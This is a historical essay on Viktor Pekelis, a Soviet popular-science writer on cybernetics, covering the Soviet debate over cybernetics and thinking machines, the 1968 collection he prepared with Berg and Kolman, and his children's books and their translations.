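# Viktor Pekelis, Soviet popular-science writer on cybernetics

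## Pekelis's background and the return of cybernetics to Soviet print

Viktor Davydovich Pekelis (born 1921) was a Soviet journalist and writer who wrote popular books on cybernetics and compiled collections of essays by leading scientists. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the name in 1947 and published his book *Cybernetics* the following year. In a 1987 author's note, Pekelis's publisher Mir counted him among the first people in the USSR to write popular science about the field. The Mitr reproduces the note in *Realize Your Potential! (Discover Your Hidden Powers) by Viktor Pekelis*.

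Pekelis's books are now of interest mainly as a record of what ordinary Soviet readers, including children, could learn about computers and the prospect of thinking machines. He probably could not have published them in 1952, when the Soviet press treated cybernetics as an American fraud. Within ten years, the Communist Party was promoting cybernetics as a tool for building communism.

### Feedback

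The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, in which information about the result of an action returns to whatever controls the action. A household thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on if the room is colder than the set temperature. As the room warms, the thermostat's readings rise, and it switches the heating off when they reach the set temperature.

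Wiener and his colleagues thought the same loop operated far beyond engineering. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), an essay by the historian Slava Gerovitch, lists some of their comparisons: the body as a self-correcting mechanism, the brain as a logical network, the mind as a computer. They also described human societies as systems that pursue goals and adjust to signals from their surroundings. These comparisons made the subject attractive to popular writers, who could move from a boiler to a nervous system to an economy in a few pages. They also exposed it to attack from philosophers who held that machines, organisms and societies obey different laws.

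### Press attacks, 1950–1954

The trouble began with the January 1950 cover of *Time*, which showed the Harvard Mark III, an early American computer, as a figure in military uniform, with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" According to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), Soviet journalists had a quota of anti-American material to fill, and in May Boris Agapov, the science editor of the newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta*, used the cover for an article. He mocked American excitement over "thinking machines", the period's term for computers or automata that could be said to think, and introduced Wiener to Soviet readers as an old, fleshy man who smoked cigars.

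No Soviet authority had ordered the article, and it did not contain the word "cybernetics", but others took it as a signal. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters 2012) reports that research libraries withdrew Wiener's *Cybernetics* from regular circulation, and apparently only secret military libraries kept copies. In 1952 *Literaturnaya gazeta* called cybernetics a "science" of obscurantists. The next year a writer signing as "Materialist" attacked it in *Voprosy filosofii* ("Questions of Philosophy"), the country's leading philosophical journal, for applying the principles of computing machines to nature and society without regard for the differences. The 1954 edition of the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience" whose aim was to replace living workers and soldiers with machines. The charges did not fit together well, since critics called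 cybernetics worthless as science but also, as Baltic Worlds points out, an effective instrument of American military plans.

Scholars disagree about how serious the campaign was. It produced only about ten publications, and few of the critics had read Wiener. Peters finds no direct evidence that Stalin took part, and he interprets the attacks as motivated by anti-Americanism and having little to do with cybernetics itself. Soviet genetics suffered far worse in the same years. Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР* ("On the History of Cybernetics in the USSR"), proposes revising the common belief that Soviet philosophers persecuted the field. Still, even a half-hearted campaign was enough to hinder a popular writer, who had no Russian translation of Wiener to work from and whose editors had a standard reference book that called the subject a pseudoscience.

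### The two articles of 1955

The defence started in 1952, when Anatoly Kitov, a young military engineer, came across Wiener's book in one of those secret libraries, at a Moscow design bureau that worked on computers. Kitov concluded that it was serious science and took it to a former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, who proposed that they write an article together. Kitov drafted it. They then visited Sergei Sobolev, a full member of the Academy of Sciences who had worked on the Soviet atomic bomb, at his country house, and he agreed to add his name. Peters could not establish how much of the text Sobolev wrote, but Sobolev's standing gave the other two cover.

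The editors of *Voprosy filosofii* agreed to print "The Main Features of Cybernetics" if the Party gave permission. Officials at the Party's science department were sympathetic but asked for public talks first, to prepare for its publication. Kitov and Lyapunov spent the next two years giving lectures and workshops. The article came out in the summer of 1955. Flores (2022), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, describes it as the first positive coverage of the subject in the Soviet scientific press.

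Its authors divided cybernetics into the theories of information, electronic computers, and automatic control, including feedback. They put the computer at the centre, whereas Wiener's model machine was the self-correcting mechanism, such as a thermostat. In Russian the word *kibernetika* has stayed close in meaning to the study of computing ever since, which helps to explain why Soviet popular books on "cybernetics" contain so much about computers. The authors kept their language technical and avoided philosophy. They presented Wiener as a critic of capitalism, and even suggested that foreign reactionaries might have deliberately spread wild interpretations of cybernetics to put Soviet engineers off a useful science.

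"What Is Cybernetics?", printed directly after their article, was by Ernest Kolman, a much less likely defender of the subject. Kolman, later Pekelis's co-editor, was a Bolshevik philosopher with a long history of denouncing mathematicians for ideological errors. He had already set out his main argument in a 1954 lecture. The West was paying for institutes, congresses and journals of cybernetics, and Kolman thought it absurd to suppose that it did so merely to discredit Soviet psychology, when cheaper propaganda was available. He concluded that the enemy must have found something of value in cybernetics. The article also gave the subject a long and largely eastern history that included Russian mathematicians and a builder of calculating machines from St Petersburg. Peters calls this history close to outlandish. The article was still useful to editors, who could now point to a loyal Marxist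 who had declared the subject fit for Soviet readers.

### Translations and official backing

In 1958 Soviet publishers brought out Russian translations of Wiener's *Cybernetics* and *The Human Use of Human Beings*. That year Lyapunov also launched a specialist journal, *Problems of Cybernetics*, and Igor Poletaev published *Signal*, the first original Russian monograph on the subject. The Academy of Sciences set up a Council on Cybernetics in 1959 under Aksel Berg, an engineer, admiral and former deputy defence minister. When Wiener lectured in Moscow in 1960, people sat in the aisles and on the stairs, and *Voprosy filosofii* was among the journals that wanted an interview.

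The Party endorsed cybernetics at its Twenty-Second Congress in October 1961. Nikita Khrushchev called there for wider use of cybernetics and electronic computing in production, research, planning and accounting, and the new Party Program named cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism. Berg's council timed a volume, *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, to coincide with the congress. It also used state money to sponsor radio programmes called "Cybernetics in Our Lives", a television series on computers and hundreds of lectures to Party members and workers.

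The country's leading mathematicians disagreed over the foundations of cybernetics: Andrei Kolmogorov wanted to build it on information, Lyapunov on set theory, and Andrei Markov on networks of probable causes. The Council kept adding branches, including agricultural and legal cybernetics. Some branches sheltered research that had been out of favour under Stalin, such as genetics, which reappeared as "biological cybernetics". Poletaev complained in 1964 that the subject was losing all definition. After putting a letter in the wrong envelope, the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky described the mix-up to Lyapunov as "a complete cybernetics". A popular writer probably had less reason to mind, since the subject now covered almost any topic from biology to law.

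### What is recorded of Pekelis

Pekelis, born in 1921, was in his thirties during these events. The birth year comes from the Slovak library record for his *Malá encyklopédia kybernetiky* (1981), which gives no year of death. Mir spelled his patronymic "Davydovich", while the catalogue record for his *Cybernetics A to Z* (1974) has "Davidovich", so a search for his work needs both spellings. The musicologist Mikhail Pekelis was a different person.

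The fullest account of Pekelis is a one-paragraph author's note from 1987. According to The Mitr's copy, he belonged to both the Writers' Union and the Journalists' Union of the USSR, had published more than thirty books and collections, and had won prizes in national competitions for popular science. The note is publicity, so its claim that he was among the first in his field deserves some caution. The union memberships are more plainly factual and are consistent with his work as both a journalist and an author. Neither the note nor the library records give his place of birth, education, first jobs, first book or date of death, or explain how he came to cybernetics.

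Pekelis's position is clearer from the title page of *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*, where his name appears with those of Berg, the chairman of the Council on Cybernetics, and Kolman, the philosopher who had defended cybernetics in 1955. The book drew enough notice abroad that the US Army's Foreign Science and Technology Center had it translated into English.

Pekelis often worked as a compiler (*sostavitel*), the person who chose and arranged the texts in a Soviet collection. Publishers commonly credited the compiler separately from the scientific editor, a specialist who was responsible for the content. The library record for *Cybernetics Today* (1984), for example, lists I. M. Makarov as editor and Pekelis as compiler. Pekelis could therefore take charge of a book by eminent scientists without claiming to be one himself.

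### His four publishers

Pekelis's career ran through four publishing houses, each with a different readership. Detskaya Literatura ("Children's Literature") was the state publisher for children and teenagers. The Party's Central Committee created it in 1933, and it took its present name in 1963. When it was starting out, the writer Maxim Gorky asked schoolchildren through a newspaper what they wanted to read, and several thousand replied. According to exhibition notes by the Technological University library in Russia, they asked for books about the achievements of science, as well as classics, history and fairy tales. The house accordingly published many science books, including Yakov Perelman's puzzles and experiments and a history of mechanics that the library also recommends to adults. It printed its books in mass editions.

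Znanie ("Knowledge"), the publishing arm of a society that spread scientific and political knowledge, issued a work on cybernetics by L. Grinilev in 1959. An Estonian society with the same purpose published a translation, *Küberneetikast*, in 1960. *Küberneetikast* begins with the French physicist André-Marie Ampère, who in 1834 reserved the name "cybernetics" for a future science of governing society. Starting with Ampère gave the new subject a respectable European past before the text mentioned any American.

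Nauka ("Science"), the publishing house of the USSR Academy of Sciences, published the book that Pekelis prepared with Berg and Kolman. The Nauka imprint carried the Academy's authority.

Mir, also in Moscow, published Soviet science books in foreign languages. In the preface to the 1974 edition of *Cybernetics A to Z*, reprinted in Mir Titles' *Cybernetics A to Z by V. Pekelis* (2023), Pekelis acknowledged that English-speaking readers already had Wiener and plenty of popular books on cybernetics. He justified adding another because many of its chapters dealt with Soviet achievements. By then the enthusiasm of the early 1960s was fading in the Soviet Union. Peters dates the decline of Soviet cybernetics to the 1970s, when little beyond the name and a shared interest in computer modelling held its many branches together, and in the following decade the term "informatics" began to replace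 it. Mir kept selling Pekelis's books on cybernetics abroad, and published his *Cybernetic Medley* (1986) when the word "cybernetics" was already going out of use among Soviet scientists.

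## The 1960s essay collections on whether machines can think

Before Pekelis joined them, Aksel Berg and Ernest Kolman had both worked on *Philosophic Questions on Cybernetics* (1961). Kolman was one of its three editors, and Berg wrote its essay on problems of control. Ware and Holland (1963), in *Soviet Cybernetics Technology*, published its preface and contents list in English for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. The 1961 book came out of discussions in 1958 and 1959 among philosophers, mathematicians, engineers and physiologists, which the Party's Academy of Social Sciences helped to organise. Its editors reported that the supporters and critics of cybernetics had started with very different views and moved closer together. They also made an argument that later appeared under Pekelis's name, that an automatic machine has only the possibilities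 its designer gives it, because a person designs it down to the smallest detail.

As chairman of the Council on Cybernetics, Berg was the most senior of the three. Kolman belonged to the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences by the time of the 1968 collection. A journal there had printed his 1955 defence of cybernetics as *Co je to kybernetika* (1956).

An earlier collection, *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics*, appeared in about 1963. Its date, publisher and Pekelis's part in it are unconfirmed. Writers in Soviet newspapers were already arguing about thinking machines by then. In 1962 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov wrote in *Nedelya*, the Sunday supplement of *Izvestia*, that machines able to think and feel could overtake humans and might one day build their own offspring without help, though he added that things had not yet gone that far. In May of that year the Ukrainian press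 reported that a computer in Kiev had controlled the pouring of steel at a factory hundreds of kilometres away while the steelworkers watched without understanding. West Germany's Social Democratic Party collected such stories in a monthly report, which Ware and Holland reprinted. The report's anonymous author thought cybernetics had almost caused a "psychosis" in the Soviet Union, which is probably an exaggeration, since the author relied on press articles and short stories.

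### The 1968 book and its American translation

Nauka published the 311-page *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* in 1968. The American translation lists Berg, Kolman and Pekelis as authors and names no editor or compiler. Pekelis was credited as the compiler of a similar collection in 1984, so he may well have compiled this one too, with Berg and Kolman as scientific editors.

Techtran Corporation, a contractor, translated the book for the US Army in 1970, but the Army had not obtained the translation rights. The translators left out some articles, which another American government service translated separately. The translators' copy of the Russian text also lacked several pages. They transliterated French names from the Cyrillic, so the science writer Albert Ducrocq appears as "Dyukrok".

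The book has three chapters. "The Argument Surrounding the Problem" opens with Kolmogorov's essay "Automata and Life" and continues with replies to it, including one by Kolman. The heading "Only an Automaton? No, a Thinking Being!" appears above Kolmogorov's essay, and "Machine Cannot Live, and Mold Cannot Think!" above Kolman's. "Cybernetics, What People Think About It" contains general accounts of the field, including essays by Ducrocq and the French computing pioneer Louis Couffignal. "Cybernetics Unexpected" is the speculative chapter. Its contributors include the Soviet mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn and two Poles, the scientist Konrad Fiałkowski and the novelist Stanisław Lem. One essay in this chapter considers whether thinking depends on the spin of elementary particles.

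### The joint foreword

Berg, Kolman and Pekelis all signed the foreword, so its arguments cannot be credited to Pekelis alone. They began by asking why cybernetics had spread into so many other sciences, from medicine to law, and answered with a precedent from physics. Mechanical, electrical and acoustic systems vibrate in similar ways, and physicists had built a general theory of oscillations on that similarity. Organisms and automatic machines also communicate and control in similar ways, which suggested that a general theory of control was possible too. The three insisted that the resemblance was only quantitative. They wrote that cybernetics does not equate a person or a society with a machine, because it studies how a body or a machine processes information to control something and leaves aside the biochemistry that makes the body alive.

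The signatories then conceded much to the enthusiasts. In 1955 the French physiologist Paul Cossa had written that a machine could not go beyond a framework fixed in advance, learn, pass from the concrete to the abstract, or exercise criticism. Thirteen years later they considered most of these denials groundless. They credited this partly to theory and partly to better components, such as semiconductors and printed circuits, which had raised the speed of computers to millions of elementary operations a second.

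They did not conclude that machines would think, writing that no cyberneticist or mathematician could yet prove that an artificial thinking being was possible, and that nobody could say how to make one. They thought the question was philosophical as well as technical, and that only an alliance of all the sciences with dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy, could answer it. They supported this with Marx's remark that humanity sets itself only problems it can solve, because a problem arises only when the material conditions for solving it exist or are forming. The quotation does not help them much, because if Marx was right, the number of people asking about thinking machines would be a sign that the means of building them were being developed.

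Next came the argument from human design. Machines do physical and mental work, the signatories held, only because people have built them to a particular design and written a particular purpose into their programs. They applied this to a list of increasingly difficult cases:

- machines that write their own programs
- machines that allow for random changes in their surroundings
- machines that solve several related problems and then find a shorter method
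- machines that correct their own faults or refuse a badly posed problem
- machines that reproduce themselves or build improved versions, which the signatories called an "almost fantastic case"

The signatories saw hardly any basis for using the word "machine" for artificial organisms with some mental life, if scientists one day grew them. They thought that stretching the concepts of "machine" and "living organism" until they merged would only cause confusion.

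Their last argument tied intelligence to society. They took from Lenin the view that consciousness is a function of the brain, and added that both natural evolution and social labour had formed the brain. The need to exchange information produces languages, and working together produces thought. "There is no meaning in speaking of 'intelligence' outside society," they wrote. On this view, a machine alone in a laboratory would not be intelligent, however well it calculated.

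### Kolmogorov's "Automata and Life"

Kolmogorov's essay began as a seminar talk at Moscow State University. A colleague named Rychkova wrote it up for general readers, and Kolmogorov warned that some of the wording was hers. He counted himself among the "extremely desperate cyberneticists", who saw no limit in principle to what they could explain about life with their methods.

Kolmogorov started with Friedrich Engels's definition of life as the form in which protein bodies exist. He thought it was correct for as long as people knew only life on Earth. Space travel had made it possible that they would meet something else, perhaps a highly organised being that looked like mould spread over rocks, so they would need a definition that did not depend on what a living thing was made of.

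Kolmogorov treated thought the same way. He held that a material system thinks if people can discuss the problems of modern science or literature intelligently with it. He argued that anyone who accepts a definition based on what a system does must also accept that people could in principle create artificial living and thinking beings. He knew Alan Turing's version of the question, whether anyone could build a machine indistinguishable from a person. He liked its simplicity but thought it missed the main point, because new life might be as highly organised as human life without resembling it.

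Some opponents argued from mathematical logic. Any sufficiently rich formal system allows meaningful questions that it cannot answer, and they concluded that a machine could only work within the system, while people could find the answers. Kolmogorov replied that this assumes a person who can answer every question and calculate without limit. No such person exists, so by the same standard human beings cannot think either.

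Others doubted that any machine could have enough parts to model a brain. Kolmogorov answered by classifying numbers according to what can be enumerated in practice. He called a number small if someone could go through all the logical functions of that many on-off inputs. Three switches have 2³ = 8 combinations of positions. A function assigns on or off to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions, and a patient person can write them all out. Five switches have 32 combinations and 2³², or 4,294,967,296, functions, too many for a person to write out. A number is medium if a person or machine can go through that many elements but not all the ways of connecting them. Kolmogorov put medium numbers at about a thousand for a person and ten billion for a machine. He held that machines could never solve problems that require an enormous search, however far technology advanced.

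He did not think modelling human consciousness was a problem of this kind. The brain has a vast number of cells, but conscious thought handles little information. He estimated that a slalom skier takes in and processes more information in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of hard thinking. Modelling conscious thought might therefore take far fewer elements than modelling the whole brain. This argument is weaker than the one from logic, because a small flow of information does not show that a small mechanism produces it.

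Kolmogorov was also impatient with people on his own side. He described a "composing" machine with about 70 songs in its memory. The machine takes the first four notes of one song, looks for the same four notes elsewhere, and copies the note that comes next. Matching seven notes would reproduce an existing song, while matching only two would leave so many choices that the result would be noise. He thought it premature to model composition before anyone could say, in objective terms, how a being that wants music differs from one that does not. He also recalled a speaker at the Moscow House of Writers who wanted to transfer medicine to engineering colleges, because differential equations describe the cycles of the body.

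### Whether human design answers Kolmogorov

Berg, Kolman and Pekelis argued from the fact that humans design machines, which does not answer Kolmogorov's question about what a system can do. A machine could discuss Tolstoy intelligently even if an engineer had designed every part of it. Their argument rules out thinking machines only if a being whose purposes came from outside cannot think for itself, and they did not defend that premise.

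Kolmogorov's remarks on purpose make this view hard to defend. Cyberneticists usually defined their subject as the study of systems with a purpose, and he objected that this left out how such systems arise from ordinary cause and effect. He regarded a crystal, which grows in a suitable medium but has no organs, as an intermediate form. Biological inheritance appears to have the purpose of preserving and improving a species, and he asked who could have set that purpose except the system itself. He also said that purposes change in the course of evolution. Machines that copied and improved themselves, which the signatories were willing to imagine, could presumably change in a similar way, and after enough generations their aims might have little to do with the original program.

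The signatories' remark about artificial organisms is weaker. Kolmogorov had complained about people who avoid the question by defining a machine as nothing more than an artificial creation of man, a tactic he called "hardly intelligent". The signatories come close to the same tactic when they refuse to call an artificial organism with a mental life a "machine", since they allow that people might create a thinking being and object only to the name.

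Kolman's own reply, "Once More on a Sense of Size", is more detailed. He argued against Kolmogorov by quoting Kolmogorov's own entry on cybernetics in the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, according to which machines perform only auxiliary operations, for "purposes, established by man". Kolman wrote that someone who stretches the word "machine" to cover human beings might as well say that dogs and chairs are the same because both have four legs. He also thought his opponents had forgotten history, since machines are products of human labour, while human beings came from natural evolution, over a vastly longer time and out of different material.

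Yet Kolman conceded a lot. He agreed with Kolmogorov's opening point, that life should be defined by its functions rather than its chemistry, but denied that a device modelling those functions would be alive. He also accepted that if scientists could ever describe sensations, emotions and will formally, there would be no fundamental obstacle to reproducing them in machines. He asked only that everyone recognise this as a remote hypothesis. Kolmogorov had himself said that creating such beings was beyond the technology of the day, so much of their remaining disagreement was about timing and terminology.

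The argument from society is a better reply, because it bears on Kolmogorov's own test. Nobody can discuss literature without a language and some shared experience. The science-fiction writer Sever Gansovsky developed the point in the same chapter. If engineers put *War and Peace* into a machine's memory, he wrote, the machine could give the line that follows any other line, but Natasha Rostova means something only to readers who have lived through something like her dreams. He argued that a human personality needs four "biographies": the evolution of the species, the growth of the body, the inherited culture of a people and the person's own social life. A machine in a laboratory has none of them. He treated a biological robot that resembled a human being in every respect as a different problem, and added that a machine could become a person only within a stable society of its own kind, which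 for the time being was "quite hypothetical". These requirements make a thinking machine much harder to produce than Kolmogorov's definition suggests, but not impossible.

### Engineers, biologists and novelists

The other contributors to Berg and colleagues' collection did not divide neatly into two camps. The engineers Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky complained that Kolmogorov had never said what he meant by a full living being, and offered a humorous definition of their own. Such a being cries for no clear reason at the age of one, asks wise and senseless questions between three and five, sometimes washes his neck without a reminder at fifteen, and eventually dies. An artificial being would qualify if it lived such a life among people, with equal rights. Their practical complaint was that engineers cannot build a thinking machine until someone tells them how thinking works, and that Kolmogorov's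 account of a mathematician at work relied on words like "apparently". Still, they had no doubt that "thinking" automata would come, though they expected them to think quite differently from people, just as an aircraft does not fly like a bird.

Two contributors appealed to the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder, or entropy, does not decrease in an isolated system. The biologist Karl Trincher argued that machines wear out as they run, whereas living matter defies the law by repairing itself. He concluded that machines could imitate everything an organism does, including its intellectual work, except metabolism. Ducrocq thought that a machine had already escaped the law. In 1953 he had reported on an electronic fox with touch, hearing, sight, a kind of smell and a sense of orientation, which developed conditioned reflexes when left to itself. He claimed that the fox reduced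 the total entropy of itself and its surroundings. Both arguments fail because an animal takes in food and gives off heat, and the fox ran on electricity, so each became more orderly by increasing the disorder outside it.

Couffignal, who defined cybernetics as "the art of effective action", used analogies much more freely than the signatories of the foreword. He reported an experiment at a large Paris store, where takings after an advertised clearance sale followed a curve shaped like an electrical pulse in a nerve. He concluded that a fairly uniform population responds to psychological influence in a regular way. The matching curves may justify using the same equation for both, but they do not show that shoppers and nerves work alike.

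The last chapter is about living with thinking machines. Dorodnitsyn expected machines to acquire senses, emotions and a will, but he was not afraid of them, because their makers could build in the right purpose from the start. His model was the dog in Chekhov's story "Kashtanka", who leaves a kind master to return to the worse one she was attached to first. He proposed giving machines a drive to preserve their masters that would be as basic as the human instinct for self-preservation.

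Fiałkowski was less confident that people would keep control. He thought a device comparable to the human brain was hundreds of years away, but he did not believe that automata able to improve themselves and formulate their own problems would be as easy to control as a car. His solution was to join people and machines in a single system, which might produce a new humanity with little in common with the present one. He cited a proposal to have a cat's brain steer a rocket.

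Kolman raised the same worry by citing Wiener, who had compared cybernetic devices to the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend that floods its master's house. Kolman blamed capitalism for the danger and expected communist society to avoid it. He recalled that Wiener had confided his fears about the military use of cybernetics at a congress in Naples in the autumn of 1964. The date must be wrong, since Wiener died in March of that year.

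Lem thought the quarrel was a sign of a young science and would leave no trace. He pointed out that atomic scientists can turn mercury into gold but do not bother. In the same way, engineers would one day be able to copy a living brain, but nobody would, because nobody needed artificial people. He did not know whether automata would show signs of individuality once they became complex enough. If they did, he expected their individuality to differ from that of humans as much as the human body differs from an atomic reactor.

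## The popular books on cybernetics and their reception

Pekelis and N. Kobrinsky published *Bystree mysli* ("Faster than Thought") in Moscow in 1959, a year after the first Russian translations of Wiener and nine years before Pekelis's collection with Berg and Kolman. A second edition followed in 1963, and the Bratislava publisher Mladé letá brought out a Slovak translation in 1965. Milan Přadka (1973), in *Pekelis, Viktor Davidovič. Malenkaja enciklopedija o bol'šoj kibernetike*, a review for a Brno university journal, described *Bystree mysli* as a set of essays that progressed from mathematics and logic to computers and cybernetics. He thought it anticipated much of the book that Pekelis wrote alone a decade later.

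### The Little Encyclopedia

That book was *Malenkaya entsiklopediya o bolshoi kibernetike* ("Little Encyclopedia of Big Cybernetics"), which Detskaya Literatura published in 1970. It had 333 pages, illustrations by Boris Belov and a print run of 100,000 copies, and its main readers were schoolchildren. Berg wrote the preface, which is partly an appeal to them to enter the field. He told them that machines already ran automated factories, guided spacecraft, directed street traffic and made medical diagnoses. He said their generation would have to master these machines, build more complicated ones and explore parts of cybernetics that nobody had yet worked out.

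The Little Encyclopedia has 46 entries in alphabetical order. Each begins with a short definition and continues as an essay with examples, diagrams and drawings. The entry on cybernetics defines it as the science of the general principles of control, and of the means of control and their use in technology, living organisms and human society.

Computers take up the most space, as they did in much Soviet writing on cybernetics. Přadka sorted the entries into four groups and thought the one on computers was probably the largest. It covers programming, memory, reliability, how machines store numbers, and attempts to make computers translate languages or recognise speech and pictures. One entry explains the principle of Joseph Marie Jacquard, the French inventor whose looms wove patterns controlled by punched cards. Other entries deal with basic ideas such as feedback, entropy and the black box,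 a device studied only through its inputs and outputs. The rest cover neighbouring sciences, including game theory and semiotics (the study of signs), and applications such as teaching machines and electronic music.

Přadka was interested in how Pekelis taught difficult ideas. His example was the entry on formalisation, which means restating a problem in exact symbols so that a machine can work on it. Pekelis explained it by comparing an artist's description of the world, which is concrete, personal and full of images, with a scientist's, which is abstract and general and therefore more precise. Kolman's 1968 concession about machine emotions had depended on the same idea, but none of the entries Přadka names is about whether machines can think.

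### Three books in one

Mir published *Cybernetics A to Z*, the English version of the Little Encyclopedia, in 1974. The catalogue record for the English edition gives the original Russian title, and the HathiTrust digital library lists M. Samokhvalov as the translator.

In the preface that Mir Titles reproduces, Pekelis explained that he had combined three books in one volume. The first, meant for reading, was a set of short stories about the wonders of cybernetics. Each story ended with a cartoon based on ideas borrowed from cartoonists around the world. The second book consisted of detailed drawings to look through. The third was the encyclopedia itself, for use as a manual. Its entries did not depend on one another, so a reader could start at any letter.

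Pekelis had left out a great deal. He pointed out that the list of terms in a four-volume specialist encyclopedia of automation and electronics filled 100 pages, and that even the word list for a planned "small" dictionary of cybernetics took up 30.

Pekelis also promised that anyone who read the entries in order would move from simple ideas to more sophisticated ones. This is hard to believe, because the entries are arranged alphabetically and their order differs between Russian and English. In the Russian edition, the entry on cybernetics (*kibernetika*) comes more than a third of the way through, on page 124, and the one on formalisation (*formalizatsiya*) starts near the end, on page 283. In English alphabetical order, both come near the beginning. The change probably did little harm, since each entry could be understood on its own.

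### The entry on robots

The Rumpus' *I have no heart. I’m doing well with transistors and intricate electronic* (2010) reproduces passages and pictures from the "Robot" entry, which draws on all three of Pekelis's books. The pictures alone give a short history of robots in order, from those of myth to clockwork, electrical and electronic ones.

Pekelis begins the story with jokes. He writes that the clockwork men of earlier centuries "mastered" mainly delicate professions, so there were plenty of flute players, drummers, dancers and scribes, but few painters, bakers or hairdressers. The electronic robots of his own day include a "citizen" of "Kalingrad", presumably Kaliningrad, who says it has no heart but does well with transistors.

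The entry then turns from toys to the real robot assistants that Pekelis said had appeared. These "electronic dwarfs" tested cars and aircraft, worked in factory shops with unhealthy air, sank to the ocean floor and went up in rockets. He pointed out that some robots had senses that people lack. One could see light, hear sound, feel heat and steer around obstacles, but it also reacted to radioactivity and sent out signals while still several metres from the danger zone.

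The translator left this robot's name in Cyrillic as "гпту", the usual Russian abbreviation for a municipal vocational school. Boys at such a school in Omsk had built another robot in the entry, the Siberian-2. Berg had asked his readers to become builders of machines, and here they could see machines built by people only a little older than themselves.

Pekelis measured the progress of robots by what they could do. Electronic robots, he wrote, had moved away from a "superficial likeness to man" and could do many of the things that people do. Kolmogorov had used the same standard to draw a conclusion about thought, but the extracts in The Rumpus contain no such conclusion. A child could enjoy the talking robot from "Kalingrad" without deciding whether it understood what it said.

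### Cybernetic Medley

*Kiberneticheskaya smes* ("Cybernetic Medley") came out at almost the same time as the Little Encyclopedia. Josef Berger (1974) wrote in *Knihy došlé do redakce* ("Books Received"), a notice in the Czechoslovak journal *Kybernetika*, that the 1973 Czech translation appeared not quite four years after the Russian original. The original must therefore date from 1969 or 1970, though its publisher and print run are unconfirmed. The 1991 date that Goodreads gives for first publication is that of a late edition from the publisher Znanie.

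Pekelis called the book "a sort of digest", made up of "eventful short stories about cybernetics and related things". Its 50 short chapters, which are not in alphabetical order, mix articles with curiosities, mathematical puzzles and philosophical reflections. Pekelis hoped they would make people think, laugh, philosophise, feel sad or rejoice. The Little Encyclopedia is better for looking up terms such as "algorithm".

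According to Berger, *Cybernetic Medley* opens with a brief survey of the past, present and future of cybernetic technology. The longer second part covers what cybernetics could offer a range of human activities. It has chapters on machines that study history, pass sentence in court, teach and help with people's emotional problems, and others on sport, war and electronic espionage. Pekelis discussed the translation of languages under the title "The Horse Charlie". A chapter on bionics, the study of living things as models for engineering, describes animals and plants whose mechanisms engineers had not yet explained. Another is about how spoken orders from a machine affect people psychologically.

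Some chapters come closer to the arguments of the 1968 collection. "Man and God" discusses a book by Wiener, presumably *God & Golem, Inc.*, and work by a writer named Teplov, and examines religious dogma from the standpoint of information theory. "Creation, Soul, Heuristics" introduces heuristics as the science of creative thinking, which it treats as a set of rules for processing information. Kolmogorov had been impatient with composing machines, but Pekelis gave machine-made art several chapters, including one titled "Collected Machine Works".

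### Translations

Both books were published in several languages, and the order in which they appeared varied by country. The table lists the editions recorded by library catalogues, the two Czech reviews and Goodreads.

| Book | Year | Language and title | Publisher | Translator | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Encyclopedia | 1970 | Russian, *Malenkaya entsiklopediya o bolshoi kibernetike* | Detskaya Literatura | – | 333 |
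| Little Encyclopedia | 1974 | English, *Cybernetics A to Z* | Mir | M. Samokhvalov | 310 |
| Little Encyclopedia | 1977 | Spanish, *Pequeña enciclopedia de la gran cibernética* | Mir | unknown | 422 |
| Little Encyclopedia | 1981 | Slovak, *Malá encyklopédia kybernetiky* | Mladé letá | Ivan Haverlík | unknown |
| Cybernetic Medley | 1969 or 1970 | Russian, *Kiberneticheskaya smes* | unconfirmed | – | unknown |
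| Cybernetic Medley | 1973 | Czech, *O kybernetice* | Orbis | M. Kohoutová | 293 |
| Cybernetic Medley | 1973 | Spanish, *Mezcla cibernética* | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Cybernetic Medley | 1986 | English, *Cybernetic Medley* | Mir | unknown | 398 |
| Cybernetic Medley | 1987 | Latvian, *Kibernētiska mozaīka* | Zinātne | Česlavs Šklenniks | 345 |
| Cybernetic Medley | 1991 | Russian, *Kiberneticheskaya smes* | Znanie | – | 368 |

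Czech readers first got *Cybernetic Medley*, which the Prague publisher Orbis released in its Pyramida series in 1973 as *O kybernetice* ("On Cybernetics"). That year Přadka regretted that Czech children had no book like the Little Encyclopedia, not even a translation of it. Mladé letá, which had already translated *Bystree mysli*, published a Slovak version of the encyclopedia in 1981, and the library record marks it as the first edition.

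The Central American catalogue entry for Pékelis's *Pequeña enciclopedia de la gran cibernética* (1977) shows that both books were available in Spanish by 1977. English-speaking readers had only the Little Encyclopedia until 1986, when Mir published *Cybernetic Medley*. By then it was about sixteen years old, which is old for a book about computers, and it is unclear how much Pekelis had revised it.

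### Two Czech reviews

Writing for educators, Přadka complained that teachers in his own country, Czechoslovakia, often avoided teaching cybernetics to children because they considered it too abstract and complicated. He argued that they faced the same task as Soviet teachers, and he thought Pekelis had shown that a writer could explain the subject in a clear, lively and entertaining way without harmful simplification.

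He found two faults. The entry on mathematical logic covers Aristotle, the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull and Leibniz, but omits George Boole. This is a serious omission in a book about computers, because their circuits are designed using Boole's nineteenth-century algebra of true and false statements. The book also has no index of subjects or names. It has only 46 entries, so many smaller topics must be covered in entries on something else, and a child looking for one would have had to guess where. The lack of an index therefore hurt the "third book", the manual, more than the stories or the drawings.

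Berger reviewed *Cybernetic Medley* for a technical journal. He praised Pekelis's unusual talent for storytelling and thought the book would interest both specialists and general readers. He wrote that after nearly four years it needed almost no updating, apart from Pekelis's faith in ALGOL, an early programming language, and that this was true of few books.

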